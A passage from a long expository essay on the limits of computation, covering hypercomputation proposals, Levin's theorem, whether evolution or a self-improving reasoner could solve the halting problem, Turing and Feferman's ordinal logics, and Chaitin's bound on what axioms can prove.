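in units where the physical constants are 1. For one second at room temperature, this allows a factor of about 10 to the power of 54 trillion. That is absurdly generous, but BB(6) is far larger still, so she couldn't even wait for every six-state machine that halts.

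Part of this case rests on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, including one that rules out black holes that never evaporate. Borsten and Kim also leave out observers made purely of information, who could travel at the speed of light. But anyone proposing to build an oracle from a black hole has to explain what is wrong with the quantum argument.

### Infinitely precise numbers

A number between 0 and 1 can contain the whole halting table, with one binary digit for each program, like Chaitin's number T. If a metal rod were exactly that many metres long, we could get any answer by measuring it. But to learn whether just the hundredth program halts, we would have to measure the rod to within a length more than a million billion times smaller than a proton. A rod made of atoms doesn't have a length that exact, and whoever cut it would need to know the answers already.

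Hava Siegelmann's *analog recurrent neural networks* have the same problem. The strength of each connection can be any real number, with infinitely many digits. If those digits are uncomputable, the network can compute things that no Turing machine can. Someone would have to obtain an uncomputable number and store it perfectly to build such a network. The neural networks that people use store only a limited number of digits for each connection, and they run on ordinary computers.

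### Quantum machines and the brain

Quantum computers can do some tasks much faster than ordinary computers can with any known method. Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers is the best-known example. But they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute eventually, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by keeping a number for every combination of values its quantum bits could have. With 300 quantum bits that means 2³⁰⁰ numbers, which is hopeless in practice, but a Turing machine has as much memory and time as it needs.

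Tien Kieu proposed using a quantum system to tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, a task as hard as the halting problem. Once the system settles into its lowest energy, its state reveals the answer. Critics replied that the equipment would need infinite precision and that working out when the system has settled is uncomputable. Syropoulos (2009), in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, sides with Kieu and thinks hypercomputation is feasible. He also counts machines that may revise their answers as solving the halting problem. But users of such a machine can't tell when its answer is final, and if the critics are right, users of Kieu's system couldn't tell either.

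Penrose's proposal requires a law of physics whose results no program can calculate, and neurons that use it. He hopes to find that law in a future theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. Copeland and Shagrir note that under the known laws, computable starting conditions almost always lead to computable results. They mention one exception, which Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found in the wave equation in 1981. But according to Pitowsky, the starting condition it needs is so intricate that it would hardly arise in nature, and physicists never measure more than a few decimal places anyway. The law would therefore probably have to be new. Penrose expects such a law mainly because of his argument from Gödel's theorem, but that argument doesn't establish that people can do more than programs.

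*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) makes the fair point that rejecting one design doesn't show that a more ingenious one would fail. The physical thesis remains a hypothesis, though everything people have built so far is consistent with it.

### Can luck produce the halting table?

A computer that flips coins can print endless sequences that no ordinary program can, but it has zero chance of printing the halting table. *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, 1956) showed that the same is true of any particular endless sequence that no ordinary program can print.

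Suppose that a coin-flipping program had a 1% chance of printing the whole halting table. As the flips come in, its chance of success changes, and in runs that succeed it approaches 100%. So some finite series of flips must raise the chance above 90%. We write that series into a new program. For each entry in the table, the new program tries all possible further flips side by side until more than half of them, weighted by probability, agree on an answer. Over 90% of them give the correct answer, so the majority answer is always right. But the new program uses no randomness, so an ordinary program could print the halting table, which is impossible.

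The vote works only because there is a single correct table. Many tasks that no program can do have more than one acceptable answer. For these the argument fails, because two successful runs may print different tables, and a vote on each entry may produce a mixture that isn't acceptable.

Chance can succeed at some tasks that no program can do. One such task starts with a numbered list of all programs that print blocks of bits. The task is to print an endless series of blocks in which the ith block has i + 7 bits and differs from the ith block that program i prints. No program can do this, because if program k did, its kth block would have to differ from itself. But if we choose the bits by flipping coins, the first block has at most a 1 in 256 chance of being wrong, the second at most 1 in 512, and so on. These chances add up to at most 1 in 128, so the coins succeed more than 99% of the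 time.

### Levin's theorem

The halting problem has a version with many acceptable answers. It concerns programs that print "yes" or "no" if they stop. A *completion* is a table that lists the right answer for every such program that stops, and either answer for every one that doesn't. No program can print a completion, because we could then write a program that looks up its own entry and prints the opposite. But there are infinitely many completions, so the result of de Leeuw and colleagues doesn't show whether coin flips could produce one.

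A similar question arises in mathematics. Many consistent sets of axioms settle every question about whole numbers, but no program can list the axioms in any of them. Gödel hoped that mathematicians would keep recognizing new axioms as true, and could in this way settle every clearly posed yes-or-no question. Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, describes this as a loophole in Gödel's theorem. He mentions an artificial theory that no program can complete, but that random choices complete with 99% probability.

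Levin then proved that chance can't do this for arithmetic or for the table of yes-or-no programs. Only computable sequences can be computed from every completion, so he couldn't use the usual method of showing that every completion lets us compute some other uncomputable sequence. Instead, he measured *shared information*, the number of bits we save by describing two things together rather than separately, in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity. He proved that every completion for inputs of n bits shares about n bits of information with the start of one fixed sequence, such as the digits of Ω.

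Levin compares the fixed sequence to a password. A random string has about a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of containing k bits of information about a password, and no program can increase that information by processing the string. A completion contains about n bits, so a coin-flipping program has roughly a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing one.

We can get roughly that chance of success by guessing how many of the 2ⁿ programs of n bits stop. Chaitin showed that a correct count is enough to find out which ones do. We then enter what each of those programs printed and put "no" for the rest. For ten-bit programs, this gives us about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all 1,024 entries right. Flipping a coin for each entry would be far less likely to work if many of the programs stop.

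For 100-bit programs, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰. A computer making a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being right even once. These figures ignore a constant factor that Levin leaves unspecified. The factor is needed because a program could have the correct table for ten-bit programs built in. But whatever the procedure, each extra bit roughly halves the limit on its chance of success.

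### The Independence Postulate

Levin's theorem covers programs, coin flips and any combination of the two, but not intuition, black holes or unknown physics. To include these, Levin adds the *Independence Postulate*. Under this postulate, if an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and k bits of directions are enough to locate a sequence Y in the physical world, then X and Y share fewer than k + n + c bits of information, where c is a small constant.

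For example, suppose someone claims that a file on the internet contains a completion for all 1,000-bit inputs. If the file's address takes 300 bits and a definition of the fixed sequence takes 200, the file and the sequence can share little more than 500 bits. A completion would share about 1,000, so according to the postulate the file must contain a mistake, whether its author used a computer, a black hole or mathematical insight. The physical Church–Turing thesis doesn't rule out a correct file, because every file is finite, and some program prints any finite file.

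This is a postulate, which Levin calls unprovable and compares to the principle that nobody can generate power from uniform heat. His main argument is that scientists explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random, and neither kind can increase the information about a particular sequence. A process that supplied unlimited information about Ω would have to contain something elementary that had no further explanation. Levin admits that he can't rule this out. Someone who believes in an oracle will reject the postulate, and can do so without contradicting the theorem.

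When Levin presented this work in 2003, the logician Stephen Simpson objected that Levin couldn't mean "no matter what methods" literally, because one method might be to consult a halting oracle. In a message that Davis (2003) posted to a mailing list, Levin replied that he did mean it literally and would include the Oracle at Delphi. He expected that if its priestesses tried to complete the table for inputs of a reasonable length, their answers would conflict with what the programs do.

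### How could anyone recognise an oracle?

Suppose that Levin is wrong and a true oracle exists. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a bright light in the sky that flashes on or off to show whether each program halts. Someone who sees the light can't tell by looking that its answers are true. Yudkowsky concludes that she would need to have been created with faith in the light, and that the light would have to happen to work.

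She can test some of the answers. If the light indicates that a program halts, she can run the program, though it may take longer than the age of the universe to stop. If the light indicates that a program runs forever, the program may eventually halt and show that the answer was wrong, but she can never confirm the answer by watching. If the light also flashed a proof in Morse code, she could check it against axioms she already accepts. But a program that searches all possible texts would eventually find the same proof, so the answers that no program could have given her are exactly the ones she can't check in this way.

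A good record is some evidence. If the light had given the right answers on Fermat's Last Theorem and the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any flat map) long before anyone proved them, it would be sensible to take its answer on Goldbach's conjecture seriously. But for any finite list of correct answers, some program gives the same ones, so a light that has been right about every five-state machine may just be connected to a stored table. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests that the real question about the physical thesis may be whether we could ever confirm that a system can answer questions that no program can.

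She might also trust an oracle because she understands how it works, as the observer in the black hole does. She can then be no more confident that a program runs forever than she is in the physics. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) points out that each design for a hypercomputer exploits some physical theory, sometimes stretching it beyond recognition. Physicists have tested relativity only over finite times and to a limited accuracy, but the observer needs it to hold for a computation that never ends. If no flash arrives, she may have good reason to believe that the program runs forever, and she may be right, but a computer that broke down after a billion years would also have sent no flash.

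## Does evolution escape the limit?

Nobody has found a halting oracle in nature. Evolution has produced eyes, immune systems and human brains by trial and error, without any plan. But a program can also work by trial and error, so this method gives no reason to think that evolution can find answers that no calculation can.

### Evolution as a program with random bits

Natural selection needs organisms that reproduce, mutations that their offspring inherit, and differences in how many offspring survive. A program can imitate all of this by storing each organism's genes as a string of letters, randomly changing some letters in each copy, calculating how the resulting organisms would fare, and deleting the ones that would die.

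Suppose a simulation of evolution produced an organism that could decide halting. The simulation computes everything the organism does, so we could extract that part and run it as a program that decides halting. No such program exists, so evolution can't produce such an organism, however long it runs. An endless series of organisms, each a little better than the last, wouldn't be enough either, because even a program that flips coins has no chance of printing the complete table of which programs halt.

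This argument doesn't depend on exactly how evolution works. The computer scientist Richard Watson points out that many different sorting algorithms use the same basic step of comparing two items and swapping them. Similarly, he argues, we can know that natural selection happens without knowing which algorithm biological evolution is running. Some algorithms would be much faster than others, but none could compute anything that a program with random bits couldn't.

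The argument assumes, without proof, that a program can compute whatever physical processes affect the survival of organisms, or at least their probabilities. If some natural process did provide answers to halting questions, animals might evolve to use it, as some birds use the Earth's magnetic field to navigate. But the answers would come from that process, and evolution would only have produced animals that could use them.

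### Survival as a test

Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this leads them to the sea, but near a row of hotels it can lead them inland. The turtles' rule had passed an extremely long series of tests, but none near hotels. Selection is a kind of black-box testing, because it depends on what organisms do in the situations they meet, so survival doesn't prove that a behaviour will work in other situations.

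The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a simple model of evolution in which a rule makes a pattern of coloured cells grow from a single cell. The model starts with a rule that makes every pattern die at once. It then changes the rule at random, one entry at a time, and accepts changes that make the pattern live longer, as long as it still dies eventually. One of the resulting patterns dies after 51 steps. If a change affects only an entry that the pattern never uses, the lifetime stays the same, so selection can't remove the change, even if it would ruin a pattern that started differently.

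Requiring the pattern to eventually die out brings back the halting problem, because no program can tell, for every rule of this general type, whether the pattern ever will. Anyone who runs such a model therefore has to give up on some patterns after a certain time, and may reject some that would have died out later.

### Could selection have produced mathematical judgement?

Penrose used evolution to argue in the opposite direction. In a section of *The Emperor's New Mind* called "Natural selection of algorithms?", he wrote that he didn't see how selection could produce algorithms that judge whether other algorithms are valid, a judgement people seem able to make. He thought this kind of judgement was "not itself an algorithmic process" (quoted in Gigerenzer, *Strong AI and the problem of "second-order" algorithms*).

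In a summary of the book, Penrose (1990) gave two more reasons for doubt. A random change to a Turing machine would almost certainly make it useless, but evolution needs changes that alter it only slightly. Selection also depends only on an algorithm's output, so he thought selection would be hopelessly inefficient. He suggested that consciousness gave our ancestors an advantage by letting them make judgements that no algorithm could make. On this view, evolution used an uncomputable process already part of physics.

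Penrose is right that selection can't favor a valid procedure over one that merely works in every case that comes up. His point about random changes is weaker, because they are less likely to break a genome than the table of a Turing machine. For example, a copying error can duplicate a whole gene, and one copy can then change while the other keeps working.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1989) replied with a comparison to chess in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind*. The rules limit how long a game can last, so a program could in principle play perfectly by checking every possible game, but there are far too many games for this to be practical. Real chess programs consider only some of the possibilities and aren't guaranteed to win, yet Dennett would have bet his life that the best of them would always beat him. It would clearly be a mistake to conclude that these programs don't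 use algorithms because they play superbly and no practical algorithm guarantees a win.

Dennett thinks Penrose makes the same mistake about mathematicians. The brain may run an algorithm for "trying to stay alive" that happens to be very good, though not perfect, at recognising food, enemies, good arguments and mathematical truths. It might be right 999 times out of 1,000 even if no one could prove that it always gives an answer.

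Penrose responded that he had never claimed mathematicians could settle every question, only that no formal system contains all their insights. That claim depends on his argument from Gödel's theorem, which requires people to know that a system is sound. In a commentary published with Penrose's summary, the logician Martin Davis named five great logicians, including Frege and Church, who had proposed serious systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent. We would expect such errors if selection gave people a good but fallible way of judging procedures. Dennett's reply shows that being very good at mathematics is no evidence against the brain running an algorithm, though it doesn't prove that the brain runs one.

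### Chaitin's evolving programs

Gregory Chaitin, who defined the halting probability Ω, has proposed a mathematical model of evolution in which evolution appears at first to compute something uncomputable. *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) replaces organisms with programs that each print one whole number, and the larger the number, the fitter the organism. The programs can always improve, because there is always a better way to name large numbers. For example, 9 to the power of 9 can be extended to a tower of 9s, and the height of that tower can then be defined by the value of another.

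The model has only one organism at a time. A mutation is a program that takes the organism's text and outputs a new organism. Coin flips determine the mutation, so any particular n-bit mutation has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of coming up. If the mutant computes a larger number than the current organism, it replaces that organism.

Chaitin measures progress by how long it takes to reach BB(N), defined here as the largest number that a program of up to N bits can output. Like the version that counts steps, it is uncomputable. The slowest method is exhaustive search, which waits for a single mutation that replaces the current organism with the best program of up to N bits. That mutation is about N bits long, so finding it takes about 2ᴺ tries.

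It is faster for the organism to store its progress as an estimate of Ω that is never too high. As in the method for reading halting answers from Ω, the organism runs all programs side by side until the total for those that have halted reaches the estimate. It then prints how many have halted. A higher estimate makes the organism run longer and print a larger number, and once the first N digits are right, that number is roughly BB(N). But if the estimate is higher than Ω, the total never reaches it, and the organism runs forever.

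Chaitin first chooses the mutations himself, which he calls intelligent design. His mutations raise the estimate by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and he keeps each increase only if the mutant halts. If Ω again begins 0.101 in binary, between 5/8 and 6/8, the search goes roughly like this:

- Raising the estimate from 0 to 1/2 gives a mutant that halts, so we keep it.
- Raising it from 1/2 to 3/4 goes past Ω. The mutant never halts, so we go back to 1/2.
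- Raising it from 1/2 to 5/8 gives a mutant that halts, so we keep it.

These three mutations give three correct digits, and N mutations give N digits.

Random mutations take longer, but not much longer. The mutation that adds 1/2ᵏ only needs to contain the number k, which takes few bits, so it comes up roughly once in every k tries. Mutations that arrive in the wrong order do no harm, so we can wait for the first one, then the second, and so on, for a total of roughly N² tries. Leaving aside constant factors, reaching BB(100) takes about 10³⁰ mutations by exhaustive search, 100 if the mutations are chosen, and 10,000 if they are random but build on earlier success.

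An ordinary program can't do this, because it would then be able to compute BB(N). It can't carry out the step of keeping an increase only if the mutant halts. In the example, rejecting the mutant with the estimate 3/4 requires knowing that it will never halt, and no amount of waiting can establish that. Chaitin's model gets the answer from a halting oracle. He explains this in a section called "Hidden Use of Oracles", and adds that the model also needs an oracle to reject mutations that never finish producing a mutant.

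Each oracle query about one of these increases gives one digit of Ω, which is 1 if the mutant halts and 0 if it doesn't. The uncomputable information therefore comes entirely from the oracle, and the random mutations only determine when the queries happen. Chaitin says his result is possible only because the model "utilizes an uncomputable Turing oracle". *An Algorithmic God* (Chaitin, 2015), a later account for general readers, describes the model without mentioning the oracle. Readers who know only that version could easily conclude that random mutation is enough.

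Chaitin also tried a simpler programming language, in which every program halts. The organisms compute functions, and an organism is fitter if its function grows faster. He proved that random mutations keep producing programs with more deeply nested loops. But this model also needs an oracle, because running two programs on any finite number of inputs can't show which function eventually grows faster.

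Real organisms don't have an oracle to decide which of them are fitter. An antelope that is still working out which way to run when the lion arrives gets eaten, even if it would have found an escape route a minute later. If Chaitin's organisms had a deadline too, the model would throw away mutants that would have named enormous numbers, and the digits of Ω would come out wrong.

### Predicting where evolution will go

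Even if evolution can't answer undecidable questions, some questions about evolution could themselves be undecidable. In *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an Inherent Limit on the Predictability*, Day (2018) asks whether we could use a perfect theory to predict if the 1918 influenza strain will ever cause another pandemic. He assumes that we know exactly how the population changes from each generation to the next.

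If only a few strains were possible, the model would eventually settle down or repeat itself, like a computer with limited memory, and we could run it until it did. But the smallest of influenza's eight segments has about 800 letters, which allows 4⁸⁰⁰ different sequences. Day therefore treats the number of possible populations as infinite and considers evolution that never returns to an earlier state. If the 1918 strain is going to cause another pandemic, running the model will eventually show it, but a million generations without a pandemic would not rule one out.

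Day proves that a theory can settle such questions for every possible population if and only if evolution is *progressive*, meaning that some computable rule gives each possible population its own number, and the number always rises as evolution goes on. With such a rule, we can find out whether population 500 will ever occur by running the model until it reaches a population numbered 500 or higher. If population 500 hasn't occurred by then, it never will.

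To prove the other direction, we assume that some procedure can determine which populations will ever occur. We then give odd numbers to those that never will, and number the others 2, 4, 6 and so on in order of appearance. With this numbering, evolution is progressive.

The numbers don't have to measure anything biologists would recognise as progress, such as size or complexity. Day suggests that some readers may prefer to treat the theorem as a definition of progressive evolution. I think that reading is right, because "progressive" in this sense means almost the same as "predictable".

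Day also writes that the question about the 1918 strain is unanswerable unless influenza's evolution is progressive, but this doesn't follow. The theorem is about theories that give an answer for every possible population, so there might still be a proof about this particular strain. Day accepts that theories of narrower subjects, such as drug resistance, could still be complete.

In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2018), Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil consider evolution that keeps producing more complex organisms. Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure here because random strings score highest. One measure they use instead is *sophistication*, which counts only the part of a description that captures a pattern. A million 0s and a million coin flips both have low sophistication, since the first has a very simple pattern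 and the second has none. They call evolution *strongly open-ended* if complexity keeps exceeding its previous maximum and never drops far below it.

In their model, an organism is adapted if a short program can work out from it what its environment is like. They prove that if a system's adapted states show strongly open-ended evolution, no program can compute when those states occur. If a program could, that program and the number i would be enough to describe the ith adapted state. The program stays the same for every i, and most numbers i have no pattern, so sophistication would keep dropping to a low level.

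Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give a version of Chaitin's model as their example of strongly open-ended evolution, and acknowledge that computing it "requires a solution for the Halting Problem". No ordinary program can solve that problem, so the example can't show that even one system such a program could simulate would meet their definition.

Neither theorem implies that evolution solves undecidable problems. In both, a program can compute every step of the system, and the undecidable questions are about the whole endless run. Even a program of a few lines can raise such questions, for example one that runs all other programs side by side and prints the number of each one that halts. No procedure can determine, for every number, whether this program will ever print it, and running the program doesn't show which programs run forever. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues make a similar comparison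 with survival, where we can know when a species has died out but may not be able to know that it will survive.

### Being right in the end

In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam separately published work on procedures that can change their answers. A procedure computes something *in the limit* if it changes its answer only finitely many times and its last answer is right. The self-correcting machine that answers "runs forever" until the program stops computes halting in the limit.

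BB(N) is also computable in the limit. We run all programs of up to N bits side by side and keep a record of the largest number printed by any that has halted. Eventually, every one of these programs that will ever halt has done so, and from then on the record is BB(N). Chaitin's organisms could reach BB(N) this way without an oracle, but there is no general way to tell when the record is final.

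No procedure could always signal that its answer about halting was final, because we could then decide halting by waiting for the signal. Some questions are too hard even for procedures that can revise their answers. For example, no such procedure can eventually settle, for every program, on the right answer to whether that program halts on all inputs.

An evolving population could in principle be right in the limit about whether a program halts. Suppose each organism carries an answer and survives only if that answer fits what the program has done so far. While the program is running, the survivors answer "runs forever". If it stops, mutants that answer "halts" take over. Most of the population ends up with the right answer either way, but a lineage that has survived for 100 million years with the answer "runs forever" may still be wrong.

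This is the most evolution could do, and a ten-line program can do the same more reliably. Mutations never stop, so some organisms will always have the wrong answer, and the population might die out before the program being tested halts.

We also can't find out whether evolution goes beyond computation just by observing what it produces. The philosophers Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly, in another commentary published with Penrose's summary, imagined a scientist who watches a system's outputs one at a time and guesses after each one whether a program could produce the whole series. They proved that no method of guessing, even an uncomputable one, eventually settles on the right answer for every possible system.

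To see why, suppose we choose the outputs to defeat her method. We follow a computable series until she guesses "computable", then continue with an uncomputable one until she guesses "uncomputable", then switch back, and so on. She either keeps changing her guess forever or settles on a wrong one, because we switch whenever she guesses right. Biologists would therefore have to study how evolution works, including the physics and chemistry behind it, to learn whether it goes beyond computation.

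## Can a reasoner escape the limit by improving itself?

Evolution changes organisms blindly, but a reasoner that understood its own design could choose its changes. It could rewrite its code, adopt new axioms or invent better methods, and the improved version could then improve itself again. This *self-augmentation* seems to offer a way round the diagonal argument, because each contrary program D defeats only the tester inside it, and a reasoner that changes itself becomes a different tester.

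### All the versions together are one program

Suppose the reasoner starts as a program R₀. It works on a halting question for a while, and then either answers it or writes an improved version of itself, R₁, which takes over. R₁ may write R₂, and so on. Then we can write:

```
S(p):
    set R to R₀
    repeat:
        run R on the question "does p halt on its own text?"
        if R answers: give the same answer and stop
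        if R writes a new version: set R to the new version
```

S is an ordinary program, only a few lines longer than R₀. Its text never changes, even if the versions it runs become very large and capable. If any version answers the question, S outputs that answer.

We can therefore build D from S in the usual way. Any answer a version gives about whether D halts is wrong. So if the versions never make a mistake, none ever answers, and D runs forever.

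Later versions can still do better than earlier ones. If we had built D from R₀ alone, without the upgrades, R₁ might immediately show that it runs forever, and R₂ might do the same for a D built from R₁. But the D built from S contains the starting point and the loop that together produce every version, so no version can show that it runs forever.

Splitting into a thousand copies that check one another's work doesn't help the reasoner, because S can run them all side by side. Coin flips don't help either, because they have no chance of producing the whole halting table. If the versions may withdraw their answers, they can eventually be right about every program, but they can't always tell when an answer is final.

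The argument assumes that the reasoner computes its own changes. A real one might also read books, do experiments or get upgrades from engineers. If a program could simulate these surroundings, we can add the simulation to S, and the argument works as before. D might then have to simulate a whole planet, so nobody could write it out, but it would still be a program that the reasoner could never correctly judge. Outside input therefore gets the reasoner past the limit only if its surroundings are uncomputable in a useful way. Radioactive noise wouldn't be enough. The reasoner would need something like a halting oracle, and it couldn't check the oracle's most important answers.

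For any given length, some version of the reasoner would be right about every program up to that length, because a program can store any finite list of answers. But as McDermott points out in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong* (1995), nobody can build such a machine without already knowing what to put in the list. The reasoner therefore can't choose that version as its successor unless it already has the answers.

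### Adding axioms without end

The best counter-proposal is to keep adding axioms. Someone who relies on a theory T presumably believes that T is consistent. *Truth and Turing* suggests that no one would work with the standard axioms for whole numbers if they thought those axioms contradicted one another. But if T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem. Adding "T is consistent" as an axiom gives a stronger theory, T₁. Adding "T₁ is consistent" gives T₂, and so on.

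This process can continue after infinitely many steps. We can combine T, T₁, T₂ and so on into one theory, T_ω. A program can list its axioms, so T_ω can't prove its own consistency either, and adding the statement that T_ω is consistent gives T_ω₊₁. The subscripts are *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω + ω, ω² and ω to the power of ω.

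In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked whether a process like this could reach every truth of a certain kind. He added statements slightly stronger than consistency, but consistency is enough for the result that follows. He knew that no purely mechanical system could reach them all, but he hoped that the only non-mechanical steps would be recognising which stages are legitimate.

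To use an infinite stage, a reasoner needs a *notation* for it, a finite text that defines the stage. The notation for stage ω is a program that lists the earlier stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. Many different programs do this, and Turing's proof uses the fact that the statement that T_ω is consistent depends on which of them we use to describe T_ω.

He showed that for every program P that never halts, there is a notation for stage ω + 1 at which the theory proves that P never halts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a short proof. It starts with this program:

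```
L(n):
    run P for n steps
    if P has not stopped: output stage n
    else: output the stage just after the one that L defines
```

L refers to its own text, which programs can do. Let U be the theory that combines all the stages on L's list, and let V be the next stage, which adds the axiom "U is consistent". If P never stops, L lists 0, 1, 2 and so on, so U is an ordinary T_ω.

We can now prove in V that P never stops. Suppose P stops. Then V appears on L's list, so U contains everything in V, including the statement that U is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so U is inconsistent. This contradicts V's axiom that U is consistent.

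Let P be the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. L takes about a minute to write down, and V then proves the conjecture in a page or so. But V proves the conjecture even if it is false, because in that case P stops, which makes V inconsistent and able to prove everything. We can learn something from the proof only if we already know that L is a legitimate notation, which means knowing that P never stops.

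This proof doesn't need the infinitely many axioms added along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same trick works at the first step. It uses a list of T's axioms with an instruction to add "0 = 1" if P ever halts. If P never halts, this is just a list of T's axioms. The statement "the theory on this list is consistent" implies that P never halts, so someone who isn't sure about P has no reason to accept it, even though it looks like a harmless addition to T.

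Turing wrote that his completeness theorem was "as usual" of no value. It showed that his system could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, if true, but only by assuming it in the choice of notation. He had wanted large ordinals with simple descriptions but got "small ordinals expressed in a very complex and artificial way".

No program can recognise all the legitimate notations and no others. If one could, another program could go through them, list everything provable at each stage, and so list every program that never halts. Turing similarly argued that if there were a method for recognising notations, a single system could replace the whole series, and Gödel's theorem would apply to that system. Even a halting oracle wouldn't be enough to recognise them. For a list such as L, we have to know at least that it produces a stage for every n, and deciding whether a program gives an output for every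 input is harder than deciding whether it halts on one.

To be safe, a reasoner could use only notations that a fixed rule approves. But a program could then generate those notations, so all the stages together would again form one theory with its own unprovable truths. Turing also proved that, with almost any reasonable system of notations, the process can't be complete if the strength of each stage depends only on its ordinal. It can reach every truth about non-halting only if some notations carry information beyond the ordinal they stand for.

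Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of *intuition*, or spontaneous judgement, and *ingenuity*, or arranging the steps so that each judgement is easy. A machine can replace ingenuity by searching through all the proofs. Intuition is still necessary for accepting new notations, and Turing thought that intuitive judgements were often right but not always. The need for intuition doesn't show that people can recognise every legitimate notation. In his review of Penrose's book, Feferman agreed with Penrose that repeatedly adding such statements gives no mechanical procedure for establishing these truths.

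### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing hoped that his method would also prove statements such as "this program halts on every input". Solomon Feferman's *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962) showed that it doesn't, and that a stronger kind of axiom makes far more statements provable.

These axioms are called *reflection principles*. The weaker kind, *local reflection*, adds "if T proves this statement, then it is true" for each statement separately. This isn't enough to prove every true statement of the form "this program halts on every input". If T proves a statement, it already proves the axiom for that statement. If T doesn't prove the statement, the search for a proof never halts, and the axiom follows from that fact. So everything provable at any stage follows from the starting theory together with all the true statements about programs that never halt.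 A machine with a halting oracle could list all those consequences. But even with a halting oracle, no machine can list exactly the programs that halt on every input, so there are some such programs that no stage proves halt on every input.

Feferman used *uniform reflection*. For each number, T may be able to prove that a program halts on that input, without being able to prove that it halts on *every* input. The new axiom is that if T proves such a statement for each number, then it is true for every number. With axioms of this kind, every true statement about whole numbers becomes provable at some stage below ω^(ω^(ω + 1)), including those that give the value of each busy beaver number and each digit of Ω.

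Feferman's proof is notoriously difficult. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives simpler proofs and works out exactly how far the process has to go if the stages can follow any ordering that a program can compute. For statements that a program halts on every input, an ordering of length ω isn't always enough, but one of length ω + 1 is. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger regard such low limits as a negative result. Turing had hoped to classify theorems by depth, with deeper ones needing higher stages, but the height of the stage a theorem needs is a poor measure of its depth if someone can encode the answer in the notation for that stage.

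As in Turing's theorem, finding a legitimate notation that leads to a proof of a statement is at least as hard as finding out that the statement is true. Feferman also showed that some single paths through the notations lead to every truth about whole numbers, so a reasoner who followed one would never have to choose a notation again. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), no formula of arithmetic can define such a path, even if the formula may begin with "there is a set of numbers such that", so no program can follow one.

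Douglas Hofstadter gave an informal version of the argument in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in reply to Lucas. Lucas can always add another Gödel sentence, but a program can also do this once someone has noticed the pattern. To get beyond the program, Lucas has to see a larger pattern, which means naming larger and larger ordinals. Each system of names eventually runs out, and no fixed rule provides all the names that later stages need. Hofstadter concluded that people will at some point lose track too. He didn't prove this, but Lucas's argument depends on people being able to keep going for ever, and Lucas gave no reason to think that they can.

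### Chaitin's bound

Chaitin found a way to measure how much a theory can prove. If a program of n bits lists everything a sound theory proves, the theory can settle at most about n digits of Ω, the halting probability.

The proof is short for the first m digits. We add a few instructions to the program so that it waits until the theory has proved what all these digits are, then prints them. The new program is n bits long plus a constant. But the digits of Ω are incompressible, so no program much shorter than m bits can print the first m of them. Therefore m can't be much larger than n. Chaitin proved the same bound for digits scattered anywhere in Ω.

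The bound also applies to a self-improving reasoner. If R₀ is a million bits long and gets nothing from outside, all its versions together can establish only about a million digits of Ω, even if later versions have trillions of lines and use axioms that R₀ didn't use. The reasoner could guess further digits and add them as axioms, but each guess would have only an even chance of being right.

Chaitin compared this to weight, saying that ten pounds of axioms can't prove a twenty-pound theorem. A theorem is "heavy" in his sense only if it contains information that the axioms don't, such as further digits of Ω. Length alone doesn't make a theorem heavy. The standard axioms for whole numbers fit on a page, and infinitely many theorems follow from them, most of them far longer.

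### Can a closed system become more intelligent?

Some people have concluded from results like this that a mind can't improve itself without outside information. They start from the fact that a closed program can hardly increase its own Kolmogorov complexity. We can describe its nth version as "what this program becomes after n rewrites", which takes only the length of the original plus enough bits to write down n, about 20 for a million rewrites. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports a proof of this kind by Matt Mahoney and infers that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

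To decide whether each program of up to N bits halts, a program must itself have a complexity of at least about N bits. This seems to imply that a closed system can't become more capable.

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky replied that this doesn't follow. Settling all those cases may require high complexity, but extra complexity doesn't necessarily bring extra ability. Random noise has the highest complexity, yet a mind that memorised a billion coin flips would be no better at mathematics. The bound is also only an upper limit. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 states could settle halting for every machine with up to 50.

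Low complexity doesn't imply low ability either. Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a vast universe, in which life evolves and civilisations spend trillions of years on science. This whole history contains about 400 bits by Kolmogorov's measure. One human brain contains far more, because picking it out from all possible brains takes a very long description. Yet it would be odd to call the brain more capable than the civilisations.

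A less exotic example is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with the rules of chess and random moves, learned only by playing against itself, and within hours was stronger than the best existing chess program. Its training used random numbers, but a deterministic generator could have supplied them. The trained player would then have had hardly any more complexity than the training program, though its ability at chess clearly wasn't limited in the same way.

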